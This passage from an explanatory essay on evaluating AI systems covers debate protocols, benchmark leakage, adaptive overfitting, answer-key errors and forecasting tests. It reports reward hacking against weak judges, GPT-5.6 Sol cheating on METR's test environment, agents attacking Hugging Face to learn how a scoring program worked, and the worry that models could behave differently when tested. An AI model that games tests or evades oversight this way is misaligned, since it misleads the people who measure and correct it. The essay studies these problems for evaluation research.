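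*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. A debater model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debates, a critic (the same model in another role) said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was right. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and wrong ones.

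| Debater | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes are indistinguishable from zero. Criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. The judges in those pairs also checked solutions much less often once they had the critic's objections, which they summarised as if they were testimony. A lead in solving problems doesn't explain the pattern, since Qwen3.5-35B leads its judge by 13 points and its criticism didn't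 help, while Qwen3.5-122B leads by less than 9 and its criticism did.

Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions, and almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Even if the rule holds, applying it requires first measuring the critic and the judge on labelled problems.

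### Training with a critic

Debate may matter more in training, where a model has thousands of chances to learn what its judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided which solutions earned a reward. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

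When the judge saw only the solution, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising, so the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would approve. With a critic arguing that each solution was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. When the model was trained directly on the answer key, accuracy reached 77.3%. The critic's stabilizing effect matters more than the small gain at the peak, because someone without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked.

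In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. It had learned to argue successfully against true statements, a case that the comparison between lying and refuting a lie doesn't cover. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but criticisms sometimes needed more room.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

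A different problem emerged when people debated physics questions before human judges. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They call these obfuscated arguments.

A debater can defend an assigned answer by choosing a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated so many plausible false assumptions that they support almost anything.

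For example, suppose a number is the product of two enormous secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false. In the debate about counting primes, he could identify the wrong half because the theorem assumed he could do any calculation. Here he has to guess which claim is false, and Alice wins if he guesses wrong.

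Bob could reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about any long argument, including a sound one. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will miss it 98% of the time, so the judge usually can't tell the flawed argument from a sound one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime example would fool a judge for long, because Bob could explain that nobody could find an error in an argument of that kind. They found no similar way to expose the physics arguments. They conclude that a debate is trustworthy only if the debaters could find a flaw by searching more or less at random, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. Many experts' best judgments aren't backed by an argument like that.

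One solution is to have the debaters write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates of this kind that an honest side can win with a feasible amount of work, even against an opponent that can do exponentially more. However, one of the attractions of debate was that debaters wouldn't have to write out the complete argument.

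### Putting a probability on every step

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) presented in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim.
3. Alice picks one claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn.
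4. Bob gives probabilities for the new parts. If they imply a different probability for the claim than he gave before, and Alice named the right direction, she earns the difference. If she named the wrong one, she loses it.
5. In the last round, a person judges a small claim directly, and that verdict takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

In the prime example, Bob says that one of the ten ranges contains a factor but he has no idea which, so he gives each of Alice's claims a 90% probability. Suppose she picks a range at random, says that 90% is too low, and the truth is then revealed. She gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Bob has neutralised the argument because his probabilities correctly reflect his uncertainty about where the factor is.

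The main theorem is that Bob can always do nearly this well on average, whatever argument Alice makes, using somewhat more computation than she does. When Bob plays that well, Alice can't average close to the top score unless nearly all her answers are right.

An honest Alice needs more favourable conditions. She must be able to answer every smaller question that comes up, and her argument must be stable, meaning that slight doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose 200 of 300 trials favour a drug, and she claims that most of them do. To make her conclusion look false, Bob has to suppose that 50 of the 200 really point the other way. That is an average doubt of 25% about each, and Alice can show that this is far too much. If her argument is instead a chain of 300 steps that must all be right, Bob only has to suppose that one unknown step is wrong. That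 takes a doubt of a third of one percent about each step, and Alice will find it much harder to show that this is too much.

If every workable argument for a true answer is as delicate as that chain, the protocol rejects the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish delicate true arguments from delicate false ones. The first version of the paper contained an error in the main theorem, and the definition of stability needed repair. A July 2026 revision corrects the error. The theorem also assumes that people judge the final small claims correctly, and it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce debaters this good.

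### Answers that survive criticism

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a correct answer as one that is critique-resilient, meaning that no critic in a given group can produce a flaw that a checker confirms within a fixed budget. The critic must supply something specific, such as a counterexample or a faulty line of algebra, and the checker rules only on that. Critics can also object that an answer leaves out too much to be checked.

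The researchers had eight models write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which made 352 questions. They kept a question only if the answer from the model that wrote it survived criticism from the other seven. Those seven also answered the question, giving 2,464 answers, and the model that wrote it had to accept or attack each one. Other models voted on the attacks, and people with advanced degrees decided when the vote was not unanimous. This took about 90 hours of human work.

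The resulting ranking of the models correlated well with results from three mathematics competitions (0.82 to 0.85). It hardly changed when a weak model such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human adjudicators. In this setting, catching mistakes was much easier than avoiding them. With GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for ground truth, 88% to 96% of each model's verdicts on other models' answers were correct, while the share of a model's own answers that were correct ranged from 16% to 99% across models.

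A good ranking doesn't show that any particular surviving answer is true. Marro and colleagues compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that 160 pairs, or 4.2%, contradicted each other. At least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong and had escaped refutation. Contradictions were common in pairs that included GPT-3.5 (14% to 18%) and almost absent between leading models (at most 0.4%). The researchers suggest that fewer errors escape as models improve. The low rate could also arise because strong models tend to make the same mistakes, and identical wrong answers don't contradict each other.

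A system that has learned from its textbooks to blame an airborne toxin would pass this test too. Critics who learned from the same textbooks would find nothing wrong, so its false answer would count as critique-resilient. If another system names the bacterium, those critics may quote the textbooks against that answer, and a checker who trusts the textbooks will uphold their objection. Marro and colleagues accept that their standard is relative to the critics, the checker and the budget, and that later critics may refute an answer that survives today. They also limit the standard to fields where errors leave something to check.

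How much survival is worth depends on how likely the critics were to expose a wrong answer. Let p be the probability that the answer is right before anyone attacks it, and d the probability that the critics would find and prove a flaw if it were wrong. If they never bring down a right answer, then

probability that a surviving answer is right = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

For an answer that starts at 70%:

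| Critics | d | Probability after surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Any number who share the answer's mistake | 0% | 70% |
| One who exposes half of all wrong answers | 50% | 82% |
| Three such critics who always miss the same errors | 50% | 82% |
| Three such critics who miss errors independently | 87.5% | 95% |

Independence also matters among judges. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven models discuss debates they had read. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% versus 8.6% of the time). On panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often (27.8% versus 11.1%).

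Researchers can't infer d, the share of mistakes that the critics find, from the critics' silence. They can estimate it by planting known mistakes in answers and counting how many the critics find, but they can only plant mistakes they already recognise, so the estimate leaves out those that nobody would yet recognise.

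## What does a test on held-out questions show?

Critics, judges and other models can all share a system's mistakes. A held-out test avoids this by comparing the system's answers with an answer key that other people compiled. Suppose a hospital draws 1,000 cases at random from those it will send to a diagnostic system, and experts establish the right diagnosis for each. The system gets 900 right. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how misleading that score can be:

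chance that the score is off by more than ε ≤ 2 × exp(−2ε²n)

where n is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, the right-hand side is 5% when ε is 0.043. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the system's accuracy over all its cases is within 4.3 points of 90%. The remaining 5% covers bad luck in the draw. If many hospitals each drew their own 1,000 cases, about one in twenty at most would get a score further off than that.

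The inequality requires no theory of how the system works, and its margin is the same whether the hospital has ten thousand cases or ten million. Because it holds for any true accuracy, its margin can be wider than necessary. For a system that is right about 90% of the time, the usual approximation gives a margin of 1.9 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, so guaranteeing a margin of one point with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 18,400.

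The bound is tighter if the system makes no errors. A system with an error rate of e has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of getting n questions right in a row. For 1,000 questions, that chance is 5% when e is about 0.3%, so a perfect score shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than that. The bound is roughly 3/n, so testers need about 30,000 answers without an error to show that a system makes fewer than one error in 10,000. A system that meets this standard and answers a million questions a day could still make nearly 100 mistakes a day.

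These bounds apply to an average, not to any single diagnosis. They are also much weaker for particular groups of patients. If the 1,000 cases cover 20 kinds of disease equally, there are only 50 of each, so the margin for any one kind is 19 points.

The calculation depends on four assumptions, each of which often fails: the test questions are a random sample of those the system will face, nobody has trained or tuned the system on them, the answer key is right, and the system behaves the same way in the test as in use.

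### Questions the system has seen

Many tests are public, and developers train models on public text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" for cases where a test's questions enter the training data, so the score reflects recall instead of ability.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, is a well-documented case. A model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and its repair has to pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID.

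Another model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the problem statement doesn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning contained the setting's name and a guess at which version of the software had introduced it.

Leaked questions can inflate a test score. Suppose a system can answer 70% of new questions, but 20 of the 100 questions in a test have leaked and it remembers all 20 answers. It answers 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 76 questions correctly, a score of 76%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every leaked question as wrong. In this example that score is 56%, which is too low because the system could have answered some of the leaked questions without having seen them. Dropping the leaked questions gives the correct 70%, but only if the testers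 know which questions leaked and those questions were as hard as the rest.

Testers can look for leaks by giving a model a few questions from a test and letting it continue the text. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did this with four public base models and 20 tests, some models wrote out other questions from the same test, including the options and answers. It also cites audits in which a programming agent stated hidden requirements that nobody had given it in 23% of its attempts, which its predecessor never did. The agent kept following these requirements even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them.

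New questions are an obvious remedy for leaks. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) generates problems automatically and checks for leaks by hiding part of a problem and asking a model to fill it in. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 filled in the hidden part of these problems much less often than they did for problems from existing tests. The answers to questions about future events can't leak, since nobody has them yet.

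Testers can also keep questions private, but they have to send them to a model to test it. Epoch AI keeps secret most of the very hard mathematics problems in its FrontierMath collection. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI ran one DeepSeek model on another company's servers for data security. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has exclusive access to some of the problems. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that it didn't train on them, although having access doesn't show that it did.

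### Tuning against the same test

A test can also become misleading without any leak, if developers keep using its scores to improve their systems. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), using records that each contained 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They put 10,000 records in a training set and another 10,000 in a held-out set.

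An imaginary analyst then picked the numbers that correlated with the label in both the training set and the held-out set, and combined the 500 strongest into one prediction rule. The rule scored over 63% on the held-out set. With 10,000 records, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the error to 1.4 points, but it doesn't apply because the analyst had used the held-out set to build the rule. By luck, each number had matched the held-out labels slightly more than half the time, and combining 500 of them added 13 points.

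Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that a competitor can do the same without seeing any labels, if the organiser of a competition reports a score for each entry:

1. Submit many lists of random yes/no answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of those lists give.

The final entry is no better than a coin toss on new questions, but its score on the test rises with every list. Testing many systems is much less harmful if their developers finish them all before seeing any scores. The table compares the two cases for a test with 1,000 questions. The second column gives the margin that holds for every system at once with 95% confidence, and the third gives roughly how far above 50% the competitor's final score would be.

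| Number of systems or random lists | Margin if nobody has seen a score | Inflation from the three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | 7 points |
| 400 | 7.0 points | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 46 points |

Organisers can prevent this by revealing less. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so a competitor learns nothing from most random lists. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a way to defeat the Ladder when a test has few questions, and suggests instead reporting an estimate based on random resampling of the questions.

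Dwork and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, which compares a system's scores on the training and held-out sets. If the scores are close, the developer receives only the training score. Otherwise, the developer receives the held-out score with random noise added. On the meaningless data, this kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the true accuracy. When 20 of the numbers did carry information about the label, the analyst could still find a good rule.

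Ordinary reuse may do less harm than these examples suggest. Blum and Hardt examined a competition to predict the quality of photographs, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. The public scores were based on 3,600 photographs and the final scores on 8,400 others, and the two differed by about as much as chance would explain. They suggest that people who check only whether their latest attempt scores well above their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

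Selective reporting is a bigger problem, because it rewards luck directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers. The Arena let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead equivalent to winning about 64% of comparisons. Experiments on the real site confirmed that submitting even identical models several times can raise the best score.

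### Questions unlike those tested

The most serious problem arises when people use a system on questions unlike those in the test. The diagnostic system described at the start got 86 of 90 infections right but only 4 of 10 inherited disorders, for an overall accuracy of 90%. At a clinic where half the patients have inherited disorders, it would be right only about 68% of the time. The clinic can work this out in advance because the test included both kinds of case. If the test had contained only infections, the clinic would have had no accuracy figure for half its patients.

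In general, suppose a system has an accuracy of a on the kinds of question in the test, and a share w of the questions it will face are of other kinds. Its overall accuracy is then somewhere between

(1 − w) × a and (1 − w) × a + w

If a system answers 90% of the tested kinds of questions correctly, and a fifth of all questions are of untested kinds, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. Adding a million more questions of the tested kinds doesn't narrow that range.

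A test needs an answer key, so it can include only questions that people have already answered. These aren't a random sample of all questions. Known methods were good enough to answer them, and people have often written about them at length, so a model can learn both the methods and the answers. A disease may remain unexplained because those methods don't work on it. A system's score on solved cases is therefore likely to overstate how well it would do on unsolved ones.

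The score could still carry over if there is good reason to think the same method works on both. A pocket calculator that has passed a test on a few thousand multiplications will probably also give the right answer to one that nobody has ever done. We can expect this because we know how calculators work and what multiplications have in common. Testers know much less about how a language model arrives at a diagnosis, and the test can't supply that knowledge.

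Scores can differ sharply even between tests that seem to measure the same skill. By August 2025, the best model had reached 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro, which also uses real software projects but has longer and more realistic tasks, started with a top score of 23.3%. The change in tasks isn't the only cause of the gap, since both tests contain faulty problems and leaks had inflated scores on the older one. The top score on the newer test rose to 80.3% within eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026.

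Fact-checking programs have a similar weakness. Developers designed most of them for short claims that a single passage can confirm, but a sentence in an AI-written research report may draw on several papers. According to Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the best traditional program correctly judged 58.5% of claims from such reports, while a program built to check them correctly judged 83.4%.

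The best way to make a test resemble actual use is to take its questions from that use, as the clerk did by checking 400 of the million numbers that a system had extracted. This works as long as somebody can answer the questions with enough effort.

### Errors in the answer key

If 5% of the entries in an answer key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A system that scores 97% must therefore have given some of the same wrong answers as the key. On a test with 100 questions, at most 95 of its 97 matches can be correct answers, so at least 2 are wrong. Its true accuracy is at most 98%, while a system that scores 95% may have made no mistakes.

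Several important tests have had far more errors than this. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced in June 2026 that an update had addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Some earlier errors had been in the problem statements or the grading program. Several models had correctly answered one public problem as written, but its author had intended a different question. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts, the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. So a test with a faulty answer key can measure accuracy poorly and still be good enough for comparing systems.

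In OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, even though three experts had approved every problem in the set before its release. Often the hidden tests checked for a detail that the problem statement didn't mention. In one problem, the tests required a function with a particular name, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.

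The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, but it amounts to about 82 of the full 500 problems, or 16%. A model that failed all 82 and solved the rest would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for honest improvement, and a model that had memorized the missing details could gain an unfair lead.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true figure could be higher, since these reviews covered only the flagged tasks.

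Even the lower count makes the top score of 80.3% hard to interpret. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the leading model must have passed more than a quarter of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial solution could pass. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

### Revising the key

If experts make this many mistakes, it may be better to keep auditing an answer key. The strongest evidence for this comes from *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which asked specialists with doctoral-level expertise to check claims in AI-written research reports from their own fields. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest. They had altered four fifths of these to introduce an error, and chosen the others because a cited source clearly supported them.

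The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Even if they got every supported claim right, they would have misjudged about half of the altered ones. Checking one claim can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of claims, so an expert who starts from scratch easily misses something.

Huang and colleagues then used a procedure they call audit-then-score. When an AI fact-checker disagrees with the key, it has to submit its evidence. An auditor compares that evidence with the reasons already recorded for the entry, and changes the entry if the new case is stronger. The fact-checker receives a score only after this audit. After four rounds with increasingly capable fact-checkers, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. The experts were much better at comparing two specific arguments than at finding all the evidence themselves.

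Amazon's essay about this work describes ground truth as a process, though in the terms used here only the answer key changes.

The procedure leaves an error in the key if every fact-checker shares it, because auditors look at an entry only when a fact-checker disputes it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had a similar gap. It examined only problems that a model often failed, so it couldn't find problems where the hidden tests wrongly accepted the model's answers.

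The other weakness is that fact-checkers help write the key used to grade them. A persuasive but false argument could change an entry and raise the score of the system that made it. The hidden claims offer some protection, since a drop in accuracy on them would show that the auditors were being misled. But like the mistakes planted to test critics, they cover only errors that people already recognise. Keeping old versions of the key, as Huang and colleagues do, at least lets others trace and reverse a bad change.

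An audited answer key is still much better than an unaudited one. Researchers found the errors in GPT-4's reference answers for MT-Bench, for instance, only by checking them. But a report needs to give the key's version with each score, and one system's lead of a point or two over another means little if the next audit may change a third of the entries.

### Systems that act on the test

AI agents can run programs and use computer networks, so they can sometimes raise their scores by interfering with a test instead of doing the task. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found this in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that breaks the task's rules. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with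 the same setup.

METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
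| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, but a model may be most likely to cheat when it can't find an honest solution. In this case, excluding them also left METR without data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are meant to take 16 hours or more.

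METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, but based this judgment on other test results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

An agent's interference can reach beyond the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

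These cases undermine the assumption that a system behaves in a test as it does in use. If a system can recognise a test, it could answer carefully there and carelessly elsewhere, and a larger test would only measure its careful behaviour more precisely. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that it could detect the cheating, but warns that a future model with fewer detected incidents might be better at hiding them. It says ruling this out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which testers don't normally get when they evaluate a model before release.

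## What do forecasts and experiments add?

Forecasts avoid the leaks that spoil other held-out tests. If a system gives a 20% chance that an outbreak will reach a third town by 30 June, its developer can't have trained it on the outcome. The system may recognise the question as a test, but that won't help it unless it can influence events.

### From question to score

A forecasting test usually runs as follows:

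1. The organiser writes a question with a deadline and names the source that will settle it, such as the health ministry's weekly count of cases.
2. Each forecaster gives a probability before the question closes.
3. After the deadline, the organiser consults the source and records what happened.
4. A scoring rule, such as the Brier score, compares each probability with the outcome, and the organiser averages the scores over many questions.

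Recording the outcome of a forecast can still introduce mistakes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for one set of questions whose outcomes an AI search tool determined.

A single outcome can't show that a forecast was wrong unless the forecast was 0% or 100%, so these scores measure the forecaster's reliability rather than the accuracy of any one forecast.

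### AI systems against expert forecasters

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms, and a program generates the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In a 2024 trial on 200 questions, the superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. They still led in autumn 2025, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025).

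The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had likely caught up with superforecasters by July 2026. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. None of these results proves equality, since a small real difference could easily go undetected. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, but the superforecasters' record there covers only 57 settled questions, compared with 521 from databases.

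The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and today's systems answer different questions, so comparing them depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the superforecasters answered a large number of questions under severe time limits, while AI developers can now study how the questions are built. These objections are reasonable, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result.

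Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more direct comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus. It pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. On a yes/no question,

bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. The bots averaged −0.26, roughly what they would lose by giving 75% to an event that happened when the professionals had given 75.2%. A year earlier they had averaged −20, the equivalent of giving 61% instead of 75%. The latest gap is well within what chance would produce. In the spring contest, which had 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.9 points behind the professionals to 2.4 points ahead.

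Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker forecasters made the team worse.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the contest lasted only about four months. Entrants scored more the longer their forecasts stayed close to the truth, which probably favours programs that can update at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches.

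Together, these results are good evidence that the best AI systems roughly match expert forecasters on public events a few months away. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to be tested on events several years away.

### How much luck a ranking contains

A worse forecaster can beat a better one in a short contest. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with noise added to its predictions beats a perfect one in 24% of 50-question contests.

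More questions help only if their outcomes are independent, and the answers to a hundred questions about the economy may depend mostly on one election and one war. Suppose 100 events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster gives 70% every time while another gives 60%. If the events are independent, the worse forecaster gets the better Brier score about 12% of the time. If the events come in ten groups of ten, and everything in a group turns out the same way, that rises to 35%.

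Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster can exploit this. Before an election with two equally likely winners, an honest forecaster averages over both possibilities when predicting next year's policies. A gambler picks one winner and makes every forecast as if that result were certain. The gambler does disastrously if the other candidate wins, but otherwise has an excellent chance of topping the ranking. In a contest with many systems, the leader may well be one whose gamble paid off. Testing the same systems from several starting dates, each followed by a different election or crisis, would expose such gambles.

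A system can also score well by copying people. Many test questions come from platforms that publish the crowd's current estimate, and when Paleka and colleagues examined ForecastBench, it scored forecasts on unsettled questions against that estimate. They suggest measuring how much a system improves on the crowd. Betting against a market measures this. The company FutureSearch made 6% on $100,000 in about three months by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was one of the best returns in the exchange's history, and extreme winners are usually lucky as well as skilled.

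The choice of questions also limits what the scores mean. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflict.

### Testing forecasts on the past

Waiting for outcomes takes months, so researchers often "backtest" a system by asking it to forecast past events as if they had not happened yet. This again risks leaking the answers to the system, and Paleka and colleagues show that the risk is hard to remove.

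A question's inclusion in a backtest can reveal its answer. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A system given that question in a 2025 backtest can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and only her death could have settled the question sooner. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published collection had this fault, and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid it by keeping only questions that would have been settled by the test date whichever answer was correct.

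Questions written afterwards from news reports have another bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. For example, nobody would have thought to ask in advance whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, so the question itself suggests that one did. On one set of such questions, even simple classifiers got more than 80% right by exploiting patterns in the wording.

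Search engines also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and found US politics near the top, although the date only became notorious when rioters stormed the Capitol in 2021. The engine was using newer information to rank old pages. Other pages had an old date but included later updates.

A model's training data can contain the outcome it is asked to forecast, even if the event happened after the model's official cutoff date. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when told that its cutoff was a month later, it gave the date of a November meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a visit. It is safest to test a model only on events that happen after its release. Some startups wipe a bot's memory and rerun it on old questions, which removes the bot's notes but not what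 the underlying model learned in training.

Paleka and colleagues have no proof that these faults inflated any published result. But someone who sees only a high backtest score can't tell whether the model predicted the outcomes or recalled them.

### Models whose reading stops at a date

Researchers can also train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Later discoveries then become a held-out test with known answers. For example, they could train a model on text up to 1850 and ask it what causes cholera, which most physicians at the time blamed on bad air.

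If the model named contaminated water, that would be impressive, but it might not be a discovery. The English physician John Snow had already published that theory in 1849, so the model could have repeated a minority view or correctly judged that view to be the best one. To show that a model went beyond its sources, researchers would have to establish that the idea was missing from them. Many such discoveries would be evidence that the model's method is reliable, but only for questions that people eventually answered, as with any held-out test.

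Later knowledge can enter through a misdated scan, an editor's footnote in a reprint, or the modern conversations that developers use to turn a model into an assistant. Researchers can also introduce it through their questions, since asking "Could something in the water cause cholera?" gives away most of the answer. And if a model proposes 1,000 causes, someone who knows the truth can pick it out of the list, which a person in 1850 couldn't have done. The model should therefore have to rank its proposals before anybody sees them.

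*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines the same difficulty on a much smaller scale, with models that read central-bank statements to help forecast the economy. A model that has seen later commentary can remember that inflation rose after 2021 instead of inferring it from the statement. The study uses closely related models with successive training cutoff dates to test whether each does better on outcomes that its training text could have contained. A single year had too few varied outcomes to tell whether a model remembered individual quarters. Comparing forecasts made with and without the suspect model would also need more data than economic records provide, even if the models' cutoff dates were exact.

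### From predictions to experiments

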